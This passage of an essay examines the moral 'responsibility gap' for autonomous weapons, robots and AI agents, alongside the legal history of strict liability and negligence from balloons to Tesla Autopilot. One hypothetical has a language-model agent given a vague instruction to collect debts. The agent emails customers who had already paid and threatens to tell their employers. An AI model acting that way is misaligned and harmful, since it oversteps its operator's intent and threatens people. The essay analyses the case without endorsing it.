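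Sparrow thinks the officer has an excuse only when the machine acts on ends of its own, which is close to self-legislation. If "autonomous" means only that a weapon sometimes does things nobody predicted, the artillery comparison holds and the officer is responsible. Sparrow also allows for machines that are independent enough to excuse the officer but not developed enough to be responsible themselves, and he compares them to child soldiers. This comparison does little to support his argument. A commander who sends a ten-year-old into battle with a rifle cannot control whom the child shoots, and most people would blame the commander more because of that.

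Sparrow could reply that blaming the commander for using a child is different from holding the commander responsible for each death. But he concludes that deploying robot weapons is wrong because nobody could answer for their killings. If so, an officer who knowingly deploys one can likewise be blamed, at least for deploying it.

### The same argument about the Flyer

Wilbur Wright's last flight on 17 December 1903 ended when the nose dropped faster than he expected and he corrected it too late. If the aircraft had hit someone on the ground, Matthias's first premise would excuse Wilbur, since he had not foreseen the drop and could not stop it in time.

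Few people would excuse Wilbur Wright for losing control if he had chosen to fly over a crowd. He did not know that the nose would drop in the fifty-ninth second, but he knew that it might drop at any moment. He also decided whether and when to fly, and over whom. The brothers flew over an almost empty beach. No pilot could reliably correct such a drop, which would have been a reason to blame them if they had flown over a crowded fairground.

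The argument's weak point is therefore its first premise. An operator can be to blame for an accident without controlling each of the machine's movements, because the relevant control can lie in the decision to use it. The operator also doesn't need to have foreseen the particular accident, if they could have foreseen that kind of accident. Philosophers already reason this way about people. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

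Matthias does consider this general kind of knowledge in another footnote. He writes that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But people routinely use statistics to settle responsibility. If a manufacturer knows that one in a thousand of its kettles will give somebody a shock, it isn't excused by not knowing which one.

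Whether Wilbur was at fault depends on what he did before take-off, not simply on whether he lost control of the Flyer in the air. If he had cleared the beach and posted a lookout, and a stranger had still run out from behind a dune and been hurt, he might have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. The injury would then be like the loss of the Mars rover, a harm for which nobody is to blame.

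### How today's operators differ from the Wrights

Someone could object that Wilbur is too easy a case for assigning responsibility. He had helped to build the Flyer, knew that its nose would not stay level, had practised on gliders, and was the person most likely to die in a crash. A robotaxi passenger has not built the car or trained on it, and may not know which situations it handles badly.

This is a good reason to excuse the passenger, but someone else decided to put the car on the road, and that person or company usually has less of an excuse than Wilbur Wright did. The Wrights risked mainly their own lives, whereas a fleet company puts cyclists at risk who never agreed to take part. Its managers also have less to fear personally from a crash than a pilot does, so they have less motive to be cautious.

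The number of copies matters too. Suppose a fault in the software causes one crash in every million trips. A motorist who made 1,000 trips a year in such a car could expect a crash about once in a thousand years, and might reasonably ignore the risk. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day can expect one every ten days. The chance of at least one in a month is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%

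A company that deploys the same faulty design in many places at once cannot predict which street a crash will happen on, but it can be almost certain that the fault will hurt somebody. Wide deployment therefore makes harm easier to foresee and weakens ignorance as an excuse.

A more serious difference is that knowledge is divided between firms. One company may train a model, a second build it into a medical device, and a hospital buy the device for its nurses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. Each firm may also have acted sensibly given what it knew.

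Matthias's argument is also stronger for machines that change after delivery. A pilot who practised on the Flyer in the morning could expect the same aircraft in the afternoon, but an operator's experience of a learning machine can go out of date. Even so, somebody decides whether to let the machine keep learning, and within what limits. Most language models don't raise this problem in the form Matthias described, because their weights stay fixed in normal use. Their users still can't foresee everything the models will do.

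### Whether a gap is something people choose

Deborah Johnson, who later wrote the critique of the word "autonomy" with Verdicchio, argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) that no technology can create a responsibility gap by itself. Even if people decided to use machines that nobody can understand or control, they would still have to decide whether to accept an arrangement in which nobody is responsible for those machines. She accuses Matthias and Sparrow of writing as if technology developed by its own logic, when funders, regulators, customers and the public influence what engineers build.

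Johnson thinks the responsibility at issue is accountability, which she describes as a relationship where one party owes an explanation and another may ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A licensed engineer who signs off the drawings for a bridge has this relationship with the public, and a society could set up a similar one for the makers of robots. Makers who expected to answer for accidents would have more reason to prevent them.

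Her argument shows that people can always assign responsibility to someone, but not that doing so would always be fair. A school could hold its caretaker responsible for the weather on sports day, but this would be unfair because the caretaker has no control over it. Sparrow worries that holding the commanding officer responsible would be unfair in the same way.

Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015) proposes that an officer agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an unpredictable machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high post. Her agreement would make it fairer to demand an explanation or a resignation from her. But if she took every precaution, agreeing would give her a duty to answer for what the machine did without making her guilty of carelessness.

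Himmelreich (2019) instead argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that a superior can be responsible because he is in command. This agrees with the lesson of the Flyer. A commander who could have left the weapon in its hangar had some control over whether it killed anyone. If he sent it to a place where enemy soldiers were likely to surrender, he also had some control over the risk to them.

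Matthias has since focused on the people with power over these machines. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This view is much closer to Johnson's position than to the idea that learning machines make a gap inevitable.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" since 2013 without defining it exactly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for it.

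The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One illustration is a program that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Like the network in the story about tanks and clouds, it relied on the background. Most of the wolves were photographed in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the animals, the program would have to give the right answer for the actual photograph and also if the animal or the background were different. Similarly, a drone that spares a school only because it has run out of fuel is not tracking anyone's reason for sparing schools.

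The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. One model for this is the drunk driver. Another is a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot blame the coin for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do think responsibility gaps can occur. In one of their cases, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but poor training has led them to overrate the weapon. No one has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the tracing condition.

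This case is hard to explain away, and the Wrights could not have faced it. The fault might lie with whoever sent the commanders out poorly trained, but if that person had good reason to think the training was adequate, no one may be to blame. Still, the gap came from poor communication, which the army could have fixed by teaching the commanders what the programmers knew. That supports Johnson's claim that gaps come from human arrangements.

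The two conditions also allow an operator to control a machine without supervising it. If a driverless car cannot drive safely around cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane away from them. The Wrights did something similar when they chose an empty beach for flying an aeroplane that they could barely steer.

### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood (2026) argues that the tracking condition is too strict. He claims that by setting limits before launch, people can meaningfully control even weapons that nobody can guide or recall afterward.

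Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful soldier would therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers have gone indoors. The soldier might also limit how far and how long it flies, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop.

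Suppose the soldier sends this weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and it hits a bulldozer. Wood holds that the soldier controlled the weapon, though not the outcome. The same is true of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing that a civilian might be inside. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air can't choose where the bullets land either, but Wood regards this as criminal misuse of control rather than a lack of it.

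Wood's example against the tracking condition is a thermostat. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and its adjustments are in a sense his, because they follow from what he wanted. He then imagines a cleverer thermostat that senses how warm he *feels* and keeps him comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the office. A colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting and may fall ill from the cold. The thermostat could not respond to this reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood does not conclude that it was out of his control, only that he had forgotten about his colleague.

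That verdict seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the tracking condition than Wood suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under control if it responds to the reasons its user acted on, even when it ignores other reasons that matter. The thermostat did respond to Wood's wish for comfort, so he is responsible for the cold room on both accounts.

Wood calls such machines *will-extending*. A machine extends its user's will if the user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and knows how to narrow the range of outcomes. Pressing the launch button without that competence is not enough.

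People hand over their judgement to a *will-offloading* system. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets for a soldier to approve. The soldier seems to make every decision, but he sees the recommendation first and it influences his thinking. If he trusts the software more than himself, he becomes what Wood calls a cog in a machine. Wood does not think all such software has this effect, because it depends on the software's design and the soldier's training.

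Sheridan's scale, one of those engineers use to grade autonomy, puts software that waits for approval at only level 5 and a weapon that nobody can recall near the top. But by Wood's test, a person may have more control over the weapon than over the software. A low level of autonomy therefore doesn't prove that a person has really decided anything.

Someone who offloads a decision still bears some responsibility for it. An officer who approves fifty recommendations without reading them has chosen to defer, much as the person with the coin chose to toss it. But if his superiors gave him only ten seconds for each recommendation, they deserve much of the blame.

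Wood sets aside weapons that learn in the field, so he does not fully answer Matthias, whose examples are mainly of machines that learn in use. Wood's clever thermostat, though, may use machine learning to judge its owner's comfort better. The risk seems to depend less on whether a machine learns than on how much learning can change what it does, since a thermostat can learn for years and still only heat or cool a room.

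#### An agent with a vague instruction

It is harder to decide whether losing control excuses the operator of a language-model agent. Suppose the owner of a small shop gives an agent access to her email and accounts and tells it to "get the people who owe us money to pay". The agent writes to forty customers, six of whom have already paid, and threatens to tell their employers about the debts.

If the operator had told the agent to send the standard reminder to twelve named customers, the agent would clearly have been extending her will. Because her instruction was vague, the agent had to decide who owed money and how hard to press them. She had a goal but had not decided either question herself, so the agent had little of her will to extend.

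By Wood's standard, the shop owner offloaded her judgement because, without limits on the agent, she could not reasonably foresee what it would do. The vagueness of her instruction was not enough on its own. The soldier's order to attack every armoured vehicle in a map square also leaves the choice of targets to the weapon, but the square and the sensors limit the possible results. The shop owner could have set similar limits by letting the agent use only three approved letters, or by reading its drafts, and the same vague instruction would then have been fairly harmless.

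She is to blame for giving an agent such wide access with so little guidance, but not for threatening anyone, because she never meant to. The developer may share the blame. In Matthias's account, a manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that lists what the device will do, but no such list can be complete for an agent that accepts any instruction in plain English. If the developer advertised the agent as safe for collecting debts, responsibility returns to the developer, as with the exploding candle, but more of it stays with her if the developer warned her to check every letter.

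### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is so worrying. Daniel Tigard denies that there is one, because holding people responsible includes several practices, and some of these still work when ordinary blame does not. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but does not think they need be a problem. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues both that autonomous systems need not lead to a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be problematic.

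*Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a reply to Königs, objects that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is by definition something that troubles people, so nobody can believe in one and be indifferent to it. This objection is mostly about wording, since Königs could call the gap a "blameless harm" and ask again what is wrong with it.

John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may feel guilty for years whichever patient she saves. Passing the choice to a colleague would only shift the burden to the colleague. Danaher suggests that if a machine chose, perhaps nobody would have to carry that burden.

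Relieving the doctor of the choice is a real benefit, especially if she would have chosen no better than the machine. But the burden has moved to the committee that decided whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. Its members made a general choice without having to look at either patient, which may well be easier to live with. The dead patient's family can still question the committee, and they should be able to.

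Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that these disagreements repeat an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If holding someone responsible mainly means resenting them, a harm for which nobody deserves resentment leaves a responsibility gap. But if it also includes asking for explanations and repairs, people can still do much of it when nobody is to blame.

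### Blame, answering and compensation

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) gives an example that helps to separate these kinds of responsibility. A well-run care home uses robots to help residents stand up. The makers developed the robots with physical therapists, and each robot adapts its pressure and speed to the person it is lifting. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

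Blame requires a fault. If the manager ignored earlier complaints, or the makers should have tested the robot near loud noises but didn't, they are to blame even though neither controlled the robot's pull on Tom's arms. If they all took proper care, losing control excuses them. Porter is stricter, and also requires that the purpose of using the robot justify the risk. Sparing staff heavy work and helping residents to stand might well justify it, but swinging residents about for a promotional video would not.

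Someone can owe compensation without being at fault. A guest who trips and breaks a vase may owe the host a new one, though nobody thinks the guest behaved badly. The home and the robot's makers benefited from the activity that injured Tom, so it seems fair that they should bear the cost rather than him. Their inability to predict what the robot would do doesn't weaken this claim, because the claim is based on who benefited.

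The duty to answer also remains, even for people who did not control the robot at the moment of the accident. Porter argues that the harm is attributable to the people who used, designed and approved the robot, because they delegated the lifting to it. Tom can reasonably ask the manager why the home bought the robot and what checks it made, and ask the makers what they tested.

They cannot pass this duty to the robot, and a printed apology from it would not have answered Tom. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) argues that responsibility depends on people recognising one another, giving reasons and responding to blame with justification or remorse, and that machines cannot take part in this.

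The manager and the makers may be willing to answer but unable to explain why the noise had such an effect, because a learned system can be very hard to interpret. Learning machines change responsibility most by making such explanations difficult. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, similarly finds no gap in culpability, but he does find gaps in accountability and in "active" responsibility, which concerns people's duty to prevent harm in the first place. The care home can reduce both gaps by keeping a record of what the robot sensed and did, and by assigning someone to read it. If it has kept no record, it cannot use its ignorance as an excuse when Tom asks what happened.

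## How the law has assigned the risk

The care home and the robot's makers may owe Tom compensation even if they all took proper care. Lawyers call this rule strict liability. Under the rule of negligence, people pay for a harm only if they were careless. An operator who truthfully says that a machine was beyond their control may have a good answer to a claim of negligence, but not to one of strict liability. When judges and legislators chose between the two rules for a new machine, they were also deciding how far that excuse could protect its operator.

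### A balloon and a motor car

New York's Supreme Court faced this choice in 1822, in *Guille v. Swan*. Guille's balloon came down in Swan's vegetable garden with Guille hanging out of the basket and calling for help. It dragged across the potatoes and radishes and did about $15 of damage. More than 200 people then broke through the fences, some to rescue him and some to look, and trampled much more of the garden. A jury ordered Guille to pay $90 for all the damage, including the crowd's.

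Guille argued that he should pay for the damage done by the balloon but not by the crowd. Chief Justice Ambrose Spencer accepted that ballooning was lawful and that a balloonist cannot steer, being "at the sport of the winds". But he counted this lack of control against Guille, because someone who knows he cannot choose where to land ought to foresee that he may land in a garden and that people will come running. Guille's skill in handling the balloon made no difference.

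The law was more lenient towards the owners of early cars. According to the claim that reached the Court of Appeals of Georgia, in September 1905 a nineteen-year-old named Percy Pybus drove a car at reckless speed into a group of children on an Atlanta street and killed a boy. Pybus had no licence and little experience. The boy's mother sued the car's owner and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. Her lawyers wanted the court to class cars with ferocious animals, because under an old rule someone who keeps an animal they know to be dangerous must pay for the harm it does, even if they guarded it carefully.

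In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a Georgia court refused to class cars with ferocious animals. Judge Powell wrote that cars are usually harmless until a person intervenes, and that the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". The owner and the garage were not liable, but a criminal court had already convicted the driver, Pybus, of involuntary manslaughter. The court in *Fielder v. Davison* later cited the decision for the general rule that liability for driving depends on negligence, not on any inherent danger in cars.

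Powell's reasoning does not extend easily to a robotaxi, which sets off with nobody at the wheel and in that respect is more like a bull than like the car of 1905. But being like a bull would not help the robotaxi's owner. Whether or not machines can have aims of their own, a bull does, and the old rule made its keeper liable because the bull might act on them.

### Aeroplanes at the owner's risk

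Legislators at first treated aeroplanes more like balloons than cars. Binzer's *Civil Aviation* (1945) describes the early statutes. Connecticut's, passed in 1911, was the first in America and made every aeronaut responsible for all injuries his voyage caused. A French bill of 1913 also made aviators pay for damage on the ground regardless of negligence.

Under the British Air Navigation Act of 1920, landowners could no longer sue for trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft flew over their property at a reasonable height. In return, the aircraft's owner was strictly liable if it, or anything falling from it, did them material damage. The owner had to pay without any proof of negligence, unless the victim's own negligence had contributed to the damage.

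In 1922 American officials proposed a similar rule in a model law, the Uniform Aeronautics Act, and more than twenty states adopted at least part of it. The strict rule covered people and property on the ground. If two aircraft collided, the ordinary law of accidents applied, presumably because both parties had chosen to fly.

In 1911 a committee of the American Bar Association objected to this approach because railway and ship operators did not have to pay for acts of God, and it saw no reason to treat aviators more harshly. Massachusetts took a middle course in 1913 by presuming that the operator had been negligent, but dropped the presumption six years later.

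The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, gave the clearest reason for strict liability in its 1938 *Restatement of Torts*. The *Restatement* summarised the judge-made law of accidents, and courts often followed it, though they were not bound to. It applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, which were not in common use and carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate. It gave flying as an example, explaining that even the best aeroplane was "so incapable of complete control" that it might crash however carefully people built, maintained and flew it.

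Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* quotes the comments that accompanied this rule. If an activity's benefits do not justify its risks, carrying it on is itself negligent. If care can remove the danger, victims can sue whoever failed to take care. The strict rule was for activities that were worth having but that no amount of care could make safe.

In another comment, the American Law Institute added that an activity may be ultrahazardous because people must carry it on under conditions they cannot predict when they start. The research institute bidt defines autonomous systems in much the same way. In 1938 the American Law Institute made the operator pay because of this lack of control, whereas Matthias sees it as a reason to hold nobody responsible.

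The *Restatement* is weaker evidence of what courts had done. Its main author, Francis Bohlen, admitted in an early draft that only a few cases supported the rule, apart from many about blasting. The aviation statutes are better evidence, because legislators had enacted them and plaintiffs could rely on them.

### The return to negligence

As flying became safer, the strict rule lost support. The officials who had proposed the Uniform Aeronautics Act withdrew it in 1943 as obsolete. By 1945 even Connecticut required proof of negligence.

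A New York court explained the reason in *Crist v. Civil Air Patrol* (1967). An aeroplane had crashed on a family's lawn shortly after take-off, injuring them and some visiting relatives. A 1933 ruling would have made the owner pay regardless of fault, but the court declined to follow it. It held that technical progress and two decades of experience had dispelled the early fear that flying was ultrahazardous. The change was hard on this family because the crew had died and fire had destroyed their log, so the best evidence of what went wrong was gone.

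The fullest debate came in the Washington Supreme Court's *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987). In December 1984 an aircraft with a newly converted engine ran out of fuel over Seattle, and its pilot crash-landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 in damage. The pilot and the aircraft's owner denied carelessness and blamed a valve made by Parker Hannifin. The trial judge held the pilot and owner strictly liable, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling five to four.

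By then the American Law Institute had issued a second *Restatement*, which replaced "ultrahazardous" with "abnormally dangerous" and listed six factors for judges to weigh. One was whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. The majority thought that regulation and better engineering now allowed careful operators to reduce the danger enough. It added that flying was common, valuable and statistically safer than driving. Because an accident could have so many causes, from metal fatigue to a bird strike, the majority wanted the person at fault to pay. It applied the same rule to test flights.

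Justice Brachtenbach, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had overlooked Crosby, the owner of the damaged garage. The same court had recently held a restaurant liable without proof of fault after a wine glass broke in a customer's hand. But under the majority's ruling, a homeowner had to prove that somebody had been careless with an aircraft, which would mean hiring experts to testify about a fuel valve. The trial judge had expected Crosby's legal costs to far exceed the damage.

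Brachtenbach's best argument is that Crosby got nothing from this flight and posed no danger to the pilot. Motorists, by contrast, endanger one another and all gain from using the road, so it is reasonable for each to bear the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Brachtenbach also noticed a tension between the majority's claims that care could control the risk and that accidents had too many causes to list.

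The second *Restatement* supported him, because a separate section kept strict liability for damage on the ground. Its drafters accepted that flying had become much safer, but they kept the rule because people on the ground cannot avoid the risk by choosing where to live, and because even a rare crash can do great harm. The majority had found no case that relied on this section and declined to be the first court to rely on it.

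Better control of aircraft explains only part of the change. Boston reviewed roughly 100 American decisions about dangerous activities for a 1999 article and found that plaintiffs rarely won by arguing for strict liability. Courts nearly always concluded that reasonable care could make the risk acceptably small, usually without any evidence in the record. American judges had come to prefer negligence in general, and they would probably be reluctant to impose strict liability for robotaxis unless a legislature told them to.

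In 1987 six states still held an aircraft's owner strictly liable for damage on the ground: Delaware, Hawaii, Minnesota, New Jersey, South Carolina and Vermont. An operator who was not the owner was liable only for negligence. Britain also kept strict liability, now in its Civil Aviation Act 1982. British aircraft are no harder to control than American ones, so the difference between the two countries reflects a choice about who should bear the remaining risk.

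### The autopilot and the lookout

These rules assume that a pilot is flying the aircraft. In July 1947 a US Army "Black Widow" fighter was flying on autopilot over Wauseon, Ohio, when it hit a small private aeroplane and killed the two people in it, Walter Hyde and Joanne Kyle. Their families sued the United States.

The Army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He never saw the other aircraft and learned that he had hit it only after he returned to base. At 220 miles an hour, he would have travelled nine-tenths of a mile between looks.

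In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed found the Army negligent. He called the duty to keep a proper and constant lookout "unavoidable" for those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control", especially one crossing an established airway. He awarded the families just under $20,000.

This was an ordinary negligence case, and the autopilot had not malfunctioned. Like Sperry's stabiliser, it could keep the aircraft steady but could not detect what was ahead. With it switched on, the pilot no longer had to hold the aircraft steady, but he still had to keep a lookout. Freed wrote at one point as if the fighter itself had been "unmindful of its duty", but he meant the people in charge of it, and their government paid.

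### "The machine did it"

Air Canada came close to arguing that a chatbot should be held responsible for what it tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

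In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

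Rivers decided the case on grounds of negligence. The airline offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked and could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have had a better defence. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so courts need not follow it.

California has since ruled out the defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 and codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute itself defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". California's legislators thus accepted that AI can be autonomous while barring the defence, although the comparison argument assumes that the two must be accepted or rejected together.

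Under AB 316, the shop owner whose agent threatened her customers over debts could not argue in a California court that the agent had acted by itself. But the statute does not make her strictly liable. A customer would still have to show that she had been careless, and she could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the threats or that the developer was partly at fault. Matthias's argument relies more on the lack of foresight and control than on the word "autonomous", so a defendant could still present much of it in court. AB 316 may therefore affect the outcomes of cases less than it affects the arguments lawyers can make.

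### A driver who trusted the car

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

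McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla has defended such cases by blaming the driver, and this worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed.

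Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her view that McGee's fault did not automatically make him the only person responsible, particularly as he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but allowed a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because they might have trouble finding the risks in an owner's manual that they had to read on the car's touchscreen. Her ruling suggests that a manual shifts responsibility to the operator, as Matthias describes, only if an ordinary driver can find and understand the warnings.

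In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Jurors put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026).

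Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had sided with Tesla. They asked the appeal court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The attorneys general argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation.

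### Moving liability to a company

McGee remained the driver, and paid attention too late. The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that drive themselves while the person in the seat does something else. The Act protects this person, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for the way the car drives, and makes an authorised company responsible instead. If a car has no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee it.

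The protection ends if the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover the person's own condition, so someone who is drunk in the seat could still commit an offence. It also does not cover people who tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to. After taking back control, the person must drive as well as a careful and competent driver would in that situation, but is not responsible for the danger the car had already created.

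The immunity applies only to criminal offences. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that it made insurers responsible for compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. An injured cyclist can claim from the insurer without first proving who wrote the faulty software, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Such a rule would have made Douglas Crosby's claim much easier. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force. In September 2026 Carrilho wrote that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

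The European Union has gone further in making manufacturers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law under which manufacturers were already strictly liable for defective products, and it makes clear that software is a product. The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But a court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

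Under the Directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after sale. According to the introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product so that it can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The owner's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes to an injured bystander. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation was smaller because McGee was also at fault.

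A maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to reveal the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. The maker's own ignorance is not enough. If the Wrights had sold aeroplanes under this rule, they might have pleaded ignorance about the centre of gravity in 1903, but that plea would have been much riskier after Bryan and Williams published their analysis of stability in 1904. It is not clear how much this defence would help the designers of a learning system, who may know that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly without knowing how.

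### Whether less control has meant less liability

No operator in these cases escaped liability just because the machine was hard to control. For balloons and early aeroplanes, the lack of control was the reason to make operators or owners pay even when they had been careful. The second premise of the comparison argument is that nobody excused the people who operated such machines. This understates their liability for damage on the ground, where the law was often harsher on them than on motorists.

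The history gives less support to the fourth premise, that a difference in degree cannot justify a new excuse. Aircraft became safer by degrees, and judges eventually relaxed the rule for that reason. A careful pilot whose engine fails today has a defence in most American states that he would not have had under Connecticut's law of 1911. So differences in degree can change what an operator owes, but in aviation the excuse became available as control *improved*.

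That pattern makes sense if courts judge operators by their care. When even good pilots often crashed, a crash was weak evidence of carelessness, and a rule based on carelessness would have left many victims without compensation. Once careful pilots seldom crashed, it became more reasonable to look for a mistake. Operators of a new and unreliable AI system are closer to the position of the early pilots, so aviation is a poor precedent for treating them leniently.

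The British user-in-charge is the one clear example of a person who is less liable because a machine is in control. Parliament excused that person because they are no longer driving and someone else is answerable for the driving, not because the car is unpredictable. A car can get authorisation only if it drives safely enough by itself and a company accepts responsibility for how it drives. If nobody had accepted that responsibility, the case for excusing the user-in-charge would be much weaker.

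Liability moved to makers for somewhat different reasons. Washington State courts began to hold car makers strictly liable for defective products in 1969, when drivers still did all the driving. They reasoned that sellers invite the public to rely on their products and can spread the cost of accidents through prices and insurance. Automation strengthens the argument, because the maker's product now does work that the driver used to do. But a maker's liability usually adds to the operator's rather than replacing it. McGee still bore twice as much responsibility for the crash as Tesla.

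### Paying and being to blame

Guille had to pay, but that does not show that he did wrong, just as a British insurer that compensates an injured cyclist does not thereby admit wrongdoing. Strict liability is partly a way to distribute losses, and insurance spreads them further.

People can also escape liability when they are at fault. A careless pilot may never have to pay a $3,000 claim that would cost $30,000 to prove. A British user-in-charge might look up from a film, see the car heading for a child and do nothing, even though touching the brake would have prevented the collision. The Act may protect this person from prosecution for the way the car was driving, but few people would think them blameless.

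Punitive damages come closer to a judgement of blame, because they are meant to punish and Florida allows them only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. The jury therefore condemned Tesla with the $200 million award in a way it did not with the $42.57 million in compensation, but it did not identify which of the company's engineers or managers deserved that condemnation. The jury's percentages also divided the compensation, whereas people can share blame without each having less of it. If two men push a third off a bridge, each is fully guilty of murder.

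## What a supervising operator can do

The law required George McGee to watch the road while his Tesla steered, and the Army pilot over Ohio to keep a lookout while his autopilot flew. Both duties require a person to keep paying attention to a machine that rarely needs correcting, and to take over quickly when it does. If nobody could do this reliably, it would be unfair to blame an operator for failing, and the fault would lie with whoever designed the job.

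### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the best-known argument that supervising an automated system demands too much of operators. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. Taking over is harder than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong, and the operator no longer gets practice from ordinary running because the machine does it.

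Bainbridge wrote that physical skills fade without use, especially "the refinements of gain and timing". Gain, the *k* in the Flyer's equation, is how strongly the pilot responds to a given error. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, whereas a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a year only watching may be a novice again, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own correction.

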